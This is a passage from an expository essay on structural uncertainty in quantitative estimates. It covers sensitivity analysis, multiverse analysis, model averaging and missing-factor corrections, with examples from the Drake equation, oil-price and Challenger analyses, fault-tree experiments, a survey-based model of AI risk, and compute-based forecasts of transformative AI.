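For products, the two indices can be very different. Suppose again that an estimate multiplies seven independent lognormal factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale the factors add, so both indices are 14 percent for every factor. On an ordinary scale, each factor has a first-order index of 0.05 percent and a total index of 70 percent, because a high value of one factor makes a large difference only when the others are high too. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) compares several methods and finds that they usually rank inputs similarly, but that the choice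 of ranges is critical.

The choice of factors matters just as much, but the indices do not measure it. In the version of the Drake equation where Fodor gave fl a log-uniform range of seven orders of magnitude, L accounts for 48 percent of the variance on a logarithmic scale and fl for 37 percent. Continents and plate tectonics have no index because they are not in the equation.

If an astronomer now adds them as one factor, log-uniform over Stern and Gerya's range of 0.000034 to 0.0017, the median of N falls about 4,000-fold, but the new factor's Sobol index is only 2 percent. The index measures the effect of uncertainty about the factor's value, which is small here because the factor's range is narrow compared with those of L and fl. It does not measure how much N changes when the factor is included.

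An analyst can include a model's structure in a sensitivity analysis by adding an input that selects a version at random, as Puy and colleagues did with their evaporation equations. Mai, Craig and Tolson (2020), in *Simultaneously determining global sensitivities of model parameters and model structure*, take a related approach to models of water flow, giving weights to the alternative equations for each process, such as the infiltration of water into soil. This lets them calculate sensitivity to individual parameters, to the choice of equation and to whole processes, with less computing than analysing every combination separately.

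### Building every version

To compare rival structures, an analyst lists the choices that informed people would defend, builds every combination, discards any that contradict themselves or count a requirement twice, and calculates an answer from each of the rest. For the Drake equation, an astronomer might treat habitable moons, settlement of other systems, and continents with plate tectonics as optional factors, and consider two curves for fl over the galaxy's history, one flat and one with Ćirković's late rise. These four two-way choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. AI forecasters can also choose among curves, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has fitted more than one to the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

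Steegen et al. (2016) call this procedure a multiverse analysis. They applied it to a psychology study of 275 women, which had reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, whom to exclude, and whether a woman who was "dating or involved with only one partner" was single. Steegen et al. found five such choices, which could be combined in 180 ways. They discarded 60 combinations as inconsistent, such as those that used two different measures of cycle length.

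The original result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Only 7 of the 120 remaining combinations gave a significant result. In a second study with 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations did. The definitions of fertile days and relationship status made the most difference in that study, while the rules for excluding women made little. These results also suggest asking a clearer question about relationships, which would have reduced the 120 combinations to 40.

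In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer complained about "whimsical" choices in data analysis. *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges, Leamer and colleagues, 1987) proposed research on how to carry uncertainty about a model through to the final conclusions. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) developed a method that plots the results of all reasonable versions of an analysis and tests them jointly. The paper's 2020 version applied the method to three findings from two studies, one of hiring discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and one of whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

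Analysts have to judge which choices are defensible. Steegen et al. admit that their list is subjective, and where possible they used options from other papers by the original researchers. For the Drake equation, an astronomer could similarly use only factors that other astronomers have published. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

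Simonsohn and colleagues also require that no two versions be redundant. If an astronomer splits fi into two fractions with the same product, counting the result as a new version would give that structure extra weight. Similarly, adding options to one of the lists would change the proportion of significant results, so 7 out of 120 does not mean that the effect has a 6 percent chance of being real.

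### Structure's share of the uncertainty

Once the versions have answers, the analyst can divide the total uncertainty into two parts:

variance of log N = average variance within versions + variance between their means.

The variance within each version comes from doubt about the values of its factors, while the variance between versions comes from doubt about how to structure the estimate. If two versions are equally likely and their means are d orders of magnitude apart, each mean is d/2 from the overall average, so the variance between versions is (d/2)².

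For seven factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3, the spread within a version is 1.26 orders of magnitude, so the variance is 1.26² = 1.59. If the two versions' means differ by three orders of magnitude, the variance between versions is 1.5² = 2.25, and structure accounts for 2.25 / (2.25 + 1.59) = 59 percent of the total. If they differ by only one order, structure accounts for 14 percent. The two variances are equal when the means differ by 2.52 orders, or a factor of about 330. If both versions have bell curves on the logarithmic scale, the combined distribution has two peaks when the means differ by more than this.

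If the values are this uncertain, a change of factors that raises an estimate tenfold accounts for only a small part of the total uncertainty.

The same calculation works for the 16 versions of the Drake equation. The table uses the middle of Stern and Gerya's range, the largest effect for moons, and the largest effect for settlement as Walters and colleagues modeled it. It assumes that all versions are equally likely and that the effects multiply.

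| Choice | Effect on N, in orders of magnitude | Share of the variance between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Continents, oceans and plate tectonics | −3.6 | 84% |
| Late rise in fl | +1.1 | 8% |
| Settlement | +1.0 | 6% |
| Habitable moons | +0.5 | 2% |

The variance between versions is 3.9. If the ranges from 1961 are log-uniform, the average variance within versions is about 2.3, nearly all of it due to L. Structure therefore accounts for 63 percent of the total, which supports the claim that the list of factors matters more than their values. But if an astronomer finds Stern and Gerya's argument unconvincing and drops their terms, structure accounts for only 22 percent of the total in the remaining eight versions. If that astronomer also knew L to within one order of magnitude, the share would rise to 81 percent.

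The share also depends on how likely each version is. If two versions have probabilities w and 1 − w, the variance between them is w(1 − w)d². When their means are three orders of magnitude apart, structure's share is 59 percent if the versions are equally likely, 34 percent if one has a probability of 90 percent, and 5 percent if one has a probability of 99 percent. The share can therefore be low even when an unlikely version would change the answer a thousandfold.

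### Averaging across versions

An analyst can combine all the versions, rather than choose one, by drawing from each in proportion to its probability. Statisticians call this model averaging. Draper used it to work out what the Stanford group could have forecast in 1980 for the price of oil in 1986. The group's main set of assumptions gave a 90 percent range of $27 to $51, far above the actual price of about $13.

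Draper weighted the ten economic models equally. The main set of assumptions got 32 percent of the weight, and the other eleven got 4 or 8 percent each, depending on how many unusual conditions they required. Draper also assumed that each forecast had a standard deviation of 25 percent. The 90 percent range widened to between $20 and $92.

Even this range did not include the actual price of $13, which was below the lowest 1 percent of the distribution. The mean also moved farther from it, rising from $39 to $46. But a price near $13 no longer looked impossible, and Draper argues that decision makers who had seen the wider range would have hedged more. Governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on such forecasts.

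The sets of assumptions and the models each accounted for about 40 percent of the variance, and errors in individual forecasts accounted for the other 20 percent. By this measure, inputs (the assumptions) and structure (the models) mattered about equally. This near tie depends on a single set of assumptions, in which OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, suddenly cuts production and demand responds little to the price. That set had an average forecast of $121 and a weight of only 4 percent, but it produced 63 percent of the variance between sets of assumptions and about half of the variance between models. Without it, the variance between models would be about one and a half times the variance between sets of assumptions.

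Through 1986, most of the gap between forecast and actual prices came from input assumptions about economic growth and oil supply outside OPEC. After 1986, the structure of the models also became a serious problem, because of how they represented the response of demand to price.

Choosing the weights is the hardest part of model averaging. With enough data, the analyst can start with equal weights and increase the weights of the versions that fit best. Draper used this method to study the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed in a booster rocket. The forecast launch temperature was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper compared six formulas for the probability that a seal would erode at 31°F.

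The data reduced the weight of the formula with no temperature effect to 0.5 percent. The other five formulas fitted the earlier flights almost equally well, so the data could not settle the choice among them. They differed mainly at temperatures nobody had tested, and their median probabilities of erosion at 31°F ranged from 69 to nearly 100 percent. The choice of formula accounted for about 30 percent of the variance.

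Many estimates have no past results to fit. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott note that models of health care cost-effectiveness are typically based on knowledge of how a system works instead of being fitted to data. The weights are then judgments, but an analyst can at least check whether other reasonable weights change the conclusion. Draper tried several sets of weights for the oil price and found that they made little difference.

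Giving some weight to every possible structure does not work. Even for ten yes-or-no observations, a fully general model has 1,023 free parameters, far more than the observations could determine. Draper recommends starting with one plausible structure and adding alternatives that the context or the data suggest.

If there is room to report only one version, a less probable one may represent the full set better than the most probable one. In a published discussion of Draper's paper, the statistician David Spiegelhalter compared six versions of an analysis of plant heights. The most probable version had a weight of 29 percent, but another with a weight of 18 percent gave conclusions closer to the average of all six.

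### Two rebuilds of a model of AI risk

Bates changed Carlsmith's model of AI risk in two essays, varying its probabilities in one and changing its structure in the other. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumes advanced AI will be invented. Bates also asked whether people would deliberately use the AI to cause a catastrophe, in order to estimate only the risk from out-of-control AI.

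The average answers for the six steps multiply to 18.7 percent. Bates then drew a value for each step at random from the survey answers, as Sandberg and colleagues had drawn their factors from published values. After 5,000 repetitions, the headline estimate was 1.6 percent, and about half of the results were below 3 percent.

Much of this fall comes from the way Bates averaged the results. The 1.6 percent is based on the geometric mean of the odds, which very low results pull down sharply. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results is about 9.6 percent. If the draws are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, however widely people disagree. The starting figure of 18.7 percent is higher than 9.6 percent because Bates also used geometric means of odds for the individual steps, and answers close to 100 percent pull those means up.

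The result also depends on drawing each step's probability independently. If one person gives all six steps a probability of 10 percent and another gives them all 99 percent, multiplying each person's own answers gives total risks that average 47 percent. Mixing their answers at random before multiplying lowers the average to 2.6 percent. In reply to a comment on the essay, Bates recalculated the survey results with each person's answers kept together. The ordinary average rose from 9.6 to 17.3 percent, and the geometric average from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Merging overlapping steps to shorten the list from six to four had little effect on the geometric average.

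In a second essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, Bates argued that researchers had spent too much effort on the probabilities in such models and too little on their structure. Carlsmith's model has no dates, so it cannot represent a solution that arrives before the catastrophe. Bates rebuilt it as a race in which the first of three outcomes to occur prevents the others: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, or a complete solution to the problem of controlling AI.

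The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for a solution was 2060. An estimate that uses only these medians always has the solution arriving too late. But about 20 percent of respondents expected the solution first, so Bates drew the dates at random from the survey while holding the probabilities of the steps fixed. The estimated risk fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The essay at one point describes this as an increase of about 30 percent, but its figures show a decrease of that size. Part of the decrease was offset by a higher risk of other bad outcomes, such as nuclear war.

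The fall from 9.8 to 6.7 percent is not directly comparable with the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent, because the first is a change in an ordinary probability and the second depends on geometric averages. The second essay also assumes that AI arrives before 2070, which the first does not. The table separates the changes.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add dates and competing outcomes | 9.8% | 6.7% |
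| Keep each person's answers together | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Use the geometric mean of odds instead of the ordinary average | 9.6% | 1.6% |

When Bates added dates and competing outcomes to the model, the estimated risk changed by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. If the original and rebuilt models are equally likely and the values within each are uncertain by only a factor of 3, the choice between them accounts for about 3 percent of the variance. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about the probabilities by about two orders of magnitude, so the values matter far more here than Bates's structural change.

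That change could only lower the estimate, because Bates added events that can prevent an AI catastrophe but no new ways for one to happen. A commenter on the first essay expected a model with several separate routes to catastrophe to give a much higher risk. Bates had searched three online forums for models with explicit probabilities and found eleven sets of numbers, all for Carlsmith's structure.

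## Factors missing from every version of an estimate

Comparing versions of an estimate shows only the effect of the choices on which they differ, not the effect of a factor that every version leaves out. NASA and Plus Magazine both estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago by assuming that each tuner does 1,000 tunings a year, a full-time workload. If the average tuner there works half-time, both estimates should be twice as high, and averaging them does not correct the error.

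Dividing the variance between structure and values has the same weakness. Suppose all 16 versions of the Drake equation lack a factor whose true value is 0.01. Every answer is then a hundred times too high, but the ratios between the answers stay the same, so structure's share of the variance is still 63 percent. Model averaging doesn't solve the problem either. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, point out that the available data usually bear on only some of a model's structural choices, so averaging leaves the others untested.

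In March 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers had left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model, and these turned out to supply most of the energy. Every version of the estimate that left them out would have contained the same mistake.

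Sometimes an estimate leaves out a factor that nobody could have listed at the time. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but its actual age is more than a hundred times his upper figure. His calculation left out the slow movement of hot rock inside the Earth, which a critic could have suggested, and heat from radioactive decay, which physicists had not yet discovered.

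### Why a car won't start

Most estimators know that their lists are incomplete, but they may still give too little weight to what is missing. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the possible reasons a car would not start into branches. One group saw the full diagram, which had six branches and a seventh category for all other problems. Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the six branches removed.

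Every group was told that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

| Cause | Full list (93 people) | First short list (29 people) | Second short list (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
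| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| All other problems, if it had absorbed the removed branches | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

People who saw the full list attributed 39 percent of failures to the branches missing from the first short list, but "all other problems" gained only 6 points when those branches were left out. With the second short list, "all other problems" gained 15 of a possible 53 points. The remaining points went to the branches that people could still see. A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a short list also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

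Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics with the full list put 6.0 percent of failures under "all other problems". The 16 with the first short list put 21.5 percent there, but should have put 44.1 percent to be consistent. The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the removed share to "all other problems", compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same list, although Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment with a similar result, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

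Expressed as odds, the students' estimates for "all other problems" were too low by a factor of 5.4 with the first short list and 5.3 with the second, and the mechanics' estimates were too low by a factor of 2.9. The experimenters compared people's judgments with other judgments instead of with records of breakdowns, so these factors measure inconsistency between groups. Estimates made with the full list may be wrong too, since the mechanics who saw it blamed the battery for 41 percent of failures and the students who saw it blamed the battery for 26 percent.

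People might also have had reasons for their answers. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) test three explanations: the removed causes may not come to mind (availability), people may think those causes belong under a remaining branch (ambiguity), or they may trust the diagram to include everything important (credibility). Only availability is a simple failure to think of something. In the first short list, the three visible branches all grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, so there is little sign that students moved starting problems to the battery in particular. The second list fits ambiguity better, since the ignition system grew 2.4-fold and mischief only 1.4-fold.

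### Naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such results. They propose that people judge the probability of a description, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If a person compares description A with description B, the judged probability of A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. Naming the separate possibilities within A usually increases its support, and naming those within B reduces the judged probability of A. "All other problems" brings little to mind, so it gets little support.

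The theory also predicts that when people judge the parts of an event separately, their probabilities for the parts add up to more than their probability for the whole. Similarly, people in the earlier fault-tree experiments judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. The effect is stronger for probabilities than for frequencies. People answered the car question with frequencies, so those who estimate probabilities may neglect unnamed causes even more.

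There is reason to distrust long lists of factors as well as short ones, because people judge a possibility more probable once it is named, even when the name gives them no new information. Someone who divides one route to a catastrophe into five can make the catastrophe seem more likely.

### A factor for everything else

The simplest remedy is to include the unlisted items in the estimate and give them a range. They become an extra term in a sum or an extra factor in a product. That factor is below 1 if the estimator mainly worries about unlisted requirements.

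The estimate with seven factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3, has a total uncertainty of a factor of 18. Adding a factor for other requirements, distributed log-uniformly from 0.01 to 1, lowers the median answer tenfold but raises the uncertainty only to a factor of 24. If the range starts at 0.0001 instead, the median falls a hundredfold and the uncertainty rises to a factor of 51. The estimator has to choose that lower limit without knowing what the other requirements are.

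An astronomer could get some idea of how much missing factors matter by checking how much each factor proposed for the Drake equation since 1961 changed N. This record probably exaggerates the effect of a typical omission, because authors rarely publish a factor that makes no difference. Some proposed factors raise N and others lower it, and an astronomer who expects unlisted opportunities as well as unlisted requirements should let the range for the missing factors extend above 1. Whenever a new factor is added to the equation, that range should shrink, or the estimate will count the same requirement twice.

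Omitting a term from a sum usually causes a smaller error than omitting a factor from a product. If someone knew how often the battery, fuel system and engine caused failures, and assumed, as the students did, that other problems made up 14 percent of the total, their estimate of the total would be too low by a factor of only 1.6. The error is large when the missing term is bigger than all the listed terms together, as it was at Castle Bravo.

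### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues address estimates of very small probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is not) × P(not sound),

where X is the catastrophe. In their example, the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. This gives

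10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second product, so the report's own calculation hardly affects the answer.

Error rates in science and medicine give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Serious flaws must be more common than retractions, because many never lead to one. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, and a check of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results.

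To make the estimate more specific, Ord and colleagues split soundness into three stages:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

A long argument can go wrong at many steps. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. After the accelerator had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the analysis had not allowed for the fact that observers can only live on a planet that has survived. Their corrected limit was one in a trillion per year, so this flaw had not led the analysis to understate the risk.

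The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. In the example, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce the answer to 2 in a billion, and raising it to one in ten would increase the answer to one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone would claim to know this probability for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva.

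For most estimates, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower as that it is higher, but a probability of one in a billion can fall only slightly and rise a great deal. The formula therefore matters mainly for extreme estimates. With the same two guesses of one in a thousand, an estimate of 10 percent would hardly change.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 0.4 percent chance that transformative AGI will arrive by 2043. This forecast is so low that even a small chance that their ten conditions are the wrong list can change it substantially. If that chance is 20 percent, and AGI would then have a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2043, the forecast rises to 6.3 percent. If the two chances are 5 and 10 percent, it rises only to 0.9 percent. Both corrections at least double the forecast, but the size of the increase depends on the two guesses.

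A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't depend on the first. Physicists gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. Several theories imply that such black holes would quickly decay. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have been dangerous. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Arguments that share a theory or a missing factor reduce the doubt less.

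### A term for the gap between model and world

Statisticians who study computer models add a term for whatever the model gets wrong:

Z = f(X) + δ,

where Z is the true quantity, f(X) is the model's answer when all its inputs are correct, and δ is the discrepancy. For a product like the Drake equation, it is easier to add δ on the logarithmic scale. The discrepancy covers missing factors and also factors that the model combines in the wrong way.

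Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, estimate the discrepancy δ from data. They fit the model's inputs as well as possible and treat the remaining gap between its predictions and the measurements as evidence about δ. They tried the method on measurements from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

Leaving out the discrepancy can also distort the values of the factors that a model does include. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a simple machine with the equation

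z = βx + δ(x) + ε,

where z is the measured output, x is the input, β is the slope and ε is measurement error. If the true relation is a curve, a straight line without δ cannot fit it, and more data only make the analyst more confident in a misleading slope. Including δ keeps the uncertainty about β wider.

This method needs measurements of the quantity the model predicts, or of something closely related. Nobody has measured N, and health economists rarely observe the lifetime costs and benefits they model. Strong and colleagues therefore estimate the discrepancy by judgment at each step of the model, asking whether the formula would give the right result if all its inputs were correct.

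The first step in NASA's piano calculation multiplies the number of families by the share that own a piano. The step fails this test because it omits pianos owned by schools and concert halls. The next step also fails because it assumes each piano is tuned once a year. Each failure shows where a discrepancy term belongs and suggests what it should include.

Strong and colleagues applied the method to a model of doctors prescribing exercise. The model estimates the value of the health gained, at £20,000 for each year of healthy life, minus the cost. It counts only heart disease, stroke and diabetes. Strong and colleagues added 48 discrepancy terms, including one for the effect of exercise on all other diseases and injuries. They gave nearly every term an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percent of the quantity it corrected.

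| Version of the model | Average net benefit per person | 95 percent range | Chance that the program is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% |
| With discrepancy terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% |
| Rebuilt | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% |

The second row has the same average and a wider range, and the extra width comes from a guess of 5 percent. But a sensitivity analysis of the 48 terms showed that the important ones all concerned one step, the calculation of how many people would develop each disease. At that step, the original model assumed that people who kept up their new exercise would do so forever. Strong and colleagues rebuilt it so that some of them stop each year, and the average benefit fell by about 70 percent. The rebuilt model's range is also narrower than the original's, partly because a smaller benefit leaves less to be uncertain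 about.

The discrepancy terms were useful here because Strong and colleagues had attached them to particular steps. A single term for the whole model would have widened the range without showing which part to improve. Even the separate terms did not show that the average was too high, because each was as likely to raise the answer as to lower it. An estimator who suspects that a product is missing fractions should give δ an average below zero on the logarithmic scale. Strong and colleagues allow this, but note that it means judging the original model wrong. The skeptic is also right that the decision might not change, since the program is more likely than not to be worth its cost in all three versions.

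The guessed size of the discrepancies also affects whether structure or input values appear to matter more. Strong and colleagues calculate that learning all the discrepancies would reduce the variance of the answer twice as much as learning all the inputs, which suggests that structure matters more. But if the discrepancies had standard deviations of 2.5 percent instead of 5, the ratio would fall from 2 to about one half, and the inputs would matter more. When Strong and colleagues varied the sizes between 2.5 and 10 percent, in 81 combinations, the same step remained the most important. The method is therefore more reliable for finding the weakest part of a model than for measuring how wrong the whole model is. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a page of software documentation, goes further and treats the discrepancy as a useful tool with no true value to discover.

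### How often past ranges were right

Estimators can replace some of this guesswork by checking how often earlier ranges contained the true value. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave ranges they thought had a 98 percent chance of containing the true value, 20 to 50 percent of the true values fell outside, rather than the expected 2 percent.

These figures imply how much wider the ranges should be. If errors follow a bell curve, a 98 percent range extends 2.33 standard deviations on each side of the middle. A range that misses 20 percent of the time extends only 1.28, so it should be 1.8 times as wide. A range that misses half the time should be 3.4 times as wide. Applying these corrections to the seven-factor estimate on a logarithmic scale raises its uncertainty from a factor of 18 to a factor of about 200 with the first correction, or about 20,000 with the second. The correction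 covers every source of error, including missing factors, without anyone having to name them. But it assumes that the new estimate is about as hard as the old questions were.

Such a check needs many past ranges whose outcomes are known. A forecaster whose 90 percent ranges are exactly right will still miss two or more out of ten 26 percent of the time, so two misses are weak evidence of overconfidence. Four or more would be strong evidence, because that would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The outcomes should also be independent. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of being right, and all seven missed. If the ranges were right and the errors independent, the probability of this would be below 1 percent, but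 the engineers were predicting the same embankment and may all have overlooked the same thing.

A good track record is not enough either, because anyone can get one by giving uselessly wide ranges. Some estimates have no track record at all. In 1978 a committee that reviewed the US government's main study of nuclear reactor accidents was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not tell by how much. Astronomers are worse off with the Drake equation, because nobody has ever learned the true value of N. Forecasters of transformative AI can at least compare their ranges with the milestones that come before it.

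## Computing power, algorithms and feedback in AI arrival forecasts

Many forecasts of transformative AI assume that building it takes a certain amount of effective compute, and then work out when a developer will have that much. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the formula is

years until arrival = log(required ÷ current effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth).

With base-10 logarithms, the first logarithm is the number of orders of magnitude remaining, and the second is the number developers cover each year. The table applies the formula to a gap of six orders of magnitude.

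| Yearly growth | Years to cross the gap | Extra years if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 13-fold | 5.4 | 0.9 |

A forecaster who sets the requirement ten times too low will be wrong by one or two years, but assuming threefold annual growth when the true figure is 13-fold produces an error of seven years. The growth-rate error is smaller when the gap is smaller, falling to 1.2 years when only one order of magnitude remains.

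Yearly growth in effective compute is the product of gains in spending, hardware and algorithms. If a forecaster leaves out a factor that grows 1.5-fold a year, the estimate will be 1.5 times too low after one year and 58 times too low after ten. Leaving a factor out of the estimated compute requirement causes an error that stays the same size.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report from 2020, put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. According to *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report from the research group Epoch AI, Cotra expected that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years and the price of computing would halve every two and a half. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Together these rates make effective compute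 grow about 2.5-fold a year.

The computing power required for training was harder to estimate. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and compared AI training with it in six ways, called anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the operations that a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the operations of all nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes that an AI model needs as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

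The other three anchors start from the brain's processing speed and the typical proportions of artificial neural networks. They differ in how long a model must work before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it: up to 17 minutes, 12 days or 32 years. Cotra considered this length of time the largest source of uncertainty.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, the most advanced model of 2020 took about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra's middle anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. At 2.5-fold growth, the formula gives 29 years, or 2049, which is close to Cotra's median. (The full model had faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later, when spending and prices reached their limits.)

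Effective compute has actually grown about 10.7-fold a year, because each year developers used 3.6 times as much computing power and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. The table shows the date the formula gives for each anchor at both growth rates.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Cotra's weight | Date at 2.5-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
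| Neural network, up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2045 | 2030 |
| Neural network, up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Neural network, up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2065 | 2037 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that every anchor was too low. The anchors' requirements differ by 13 orders of magnitude, but at the faster growth rate their dates differ by less than 13 years. Changing the growth rate moves the middle anchor's date by 18 years. At the slower rate, the requirement would have to fall ten-million-fold to move the date that far.

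### A wrong value or a missing factor?

Astral Codex Ten attributes the forecast's error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 1.3-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Correcting this value alone moves the formula's date for the middle anchor from 2050 to 2035. Correcting the growth in computing as well moves it to 2031.

Cotra had admitted to spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Cotra based the estimate mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this figure because researchers can improve results on a narrow, well-defined benchmark more easily than they can improve a transformative model. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment explains about 30 percent of the error. The rest comes from the study itself,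 which measured progress on an easy task where researchers had already found most of the large improvements.

Cotra's model also left out growth in the length of training runs, which is one reason computing grew faster than expected. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the important omission was test-time compute, the computing that a model uses while it works on an answer. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much computing to train as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, much of the recent progress came from test-time compute.

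A commenter replied that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but that using more of it soon costs more than hiring people. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson had guessed that such methods could bring AGI forward by about five years. Both figures are well below the 15 years that come from correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress, so Cotra's main error was a wrong value rather than a missing factor. The two kinds of error overlap somewhat, because better use of test-time compute could count as algorithmic progress.

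Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* describes a different weakness, which David Schneider-Joseph found. Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020. An error of 2.5 orders of magnitude would shift the date by about six years at Cotra's growth rate, or by two and a half years at the actual rate.

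Cotra's result also understated the uncertainty. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance of dates as early as the median forecast as of early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, had pointed out that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. If Cotra had let algorithmic progress range from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, the middle anchor would have given dates from 2035 to 2050 without adding a factor.

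Spending may now be a larger source of error than it was before 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that total spending on computing was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to grow only 1.4-fold a year by then. The two measures differ because total spending also includes computing for experiments and customers.

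### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could speed up if AI helps to improve AI. Suppose that a gap of five orders of magnitude remains, computing grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold a year. Closing the gap then takes 4.8 years. If AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms improve 9-fold a year and closing the gap takes 3.3 years.

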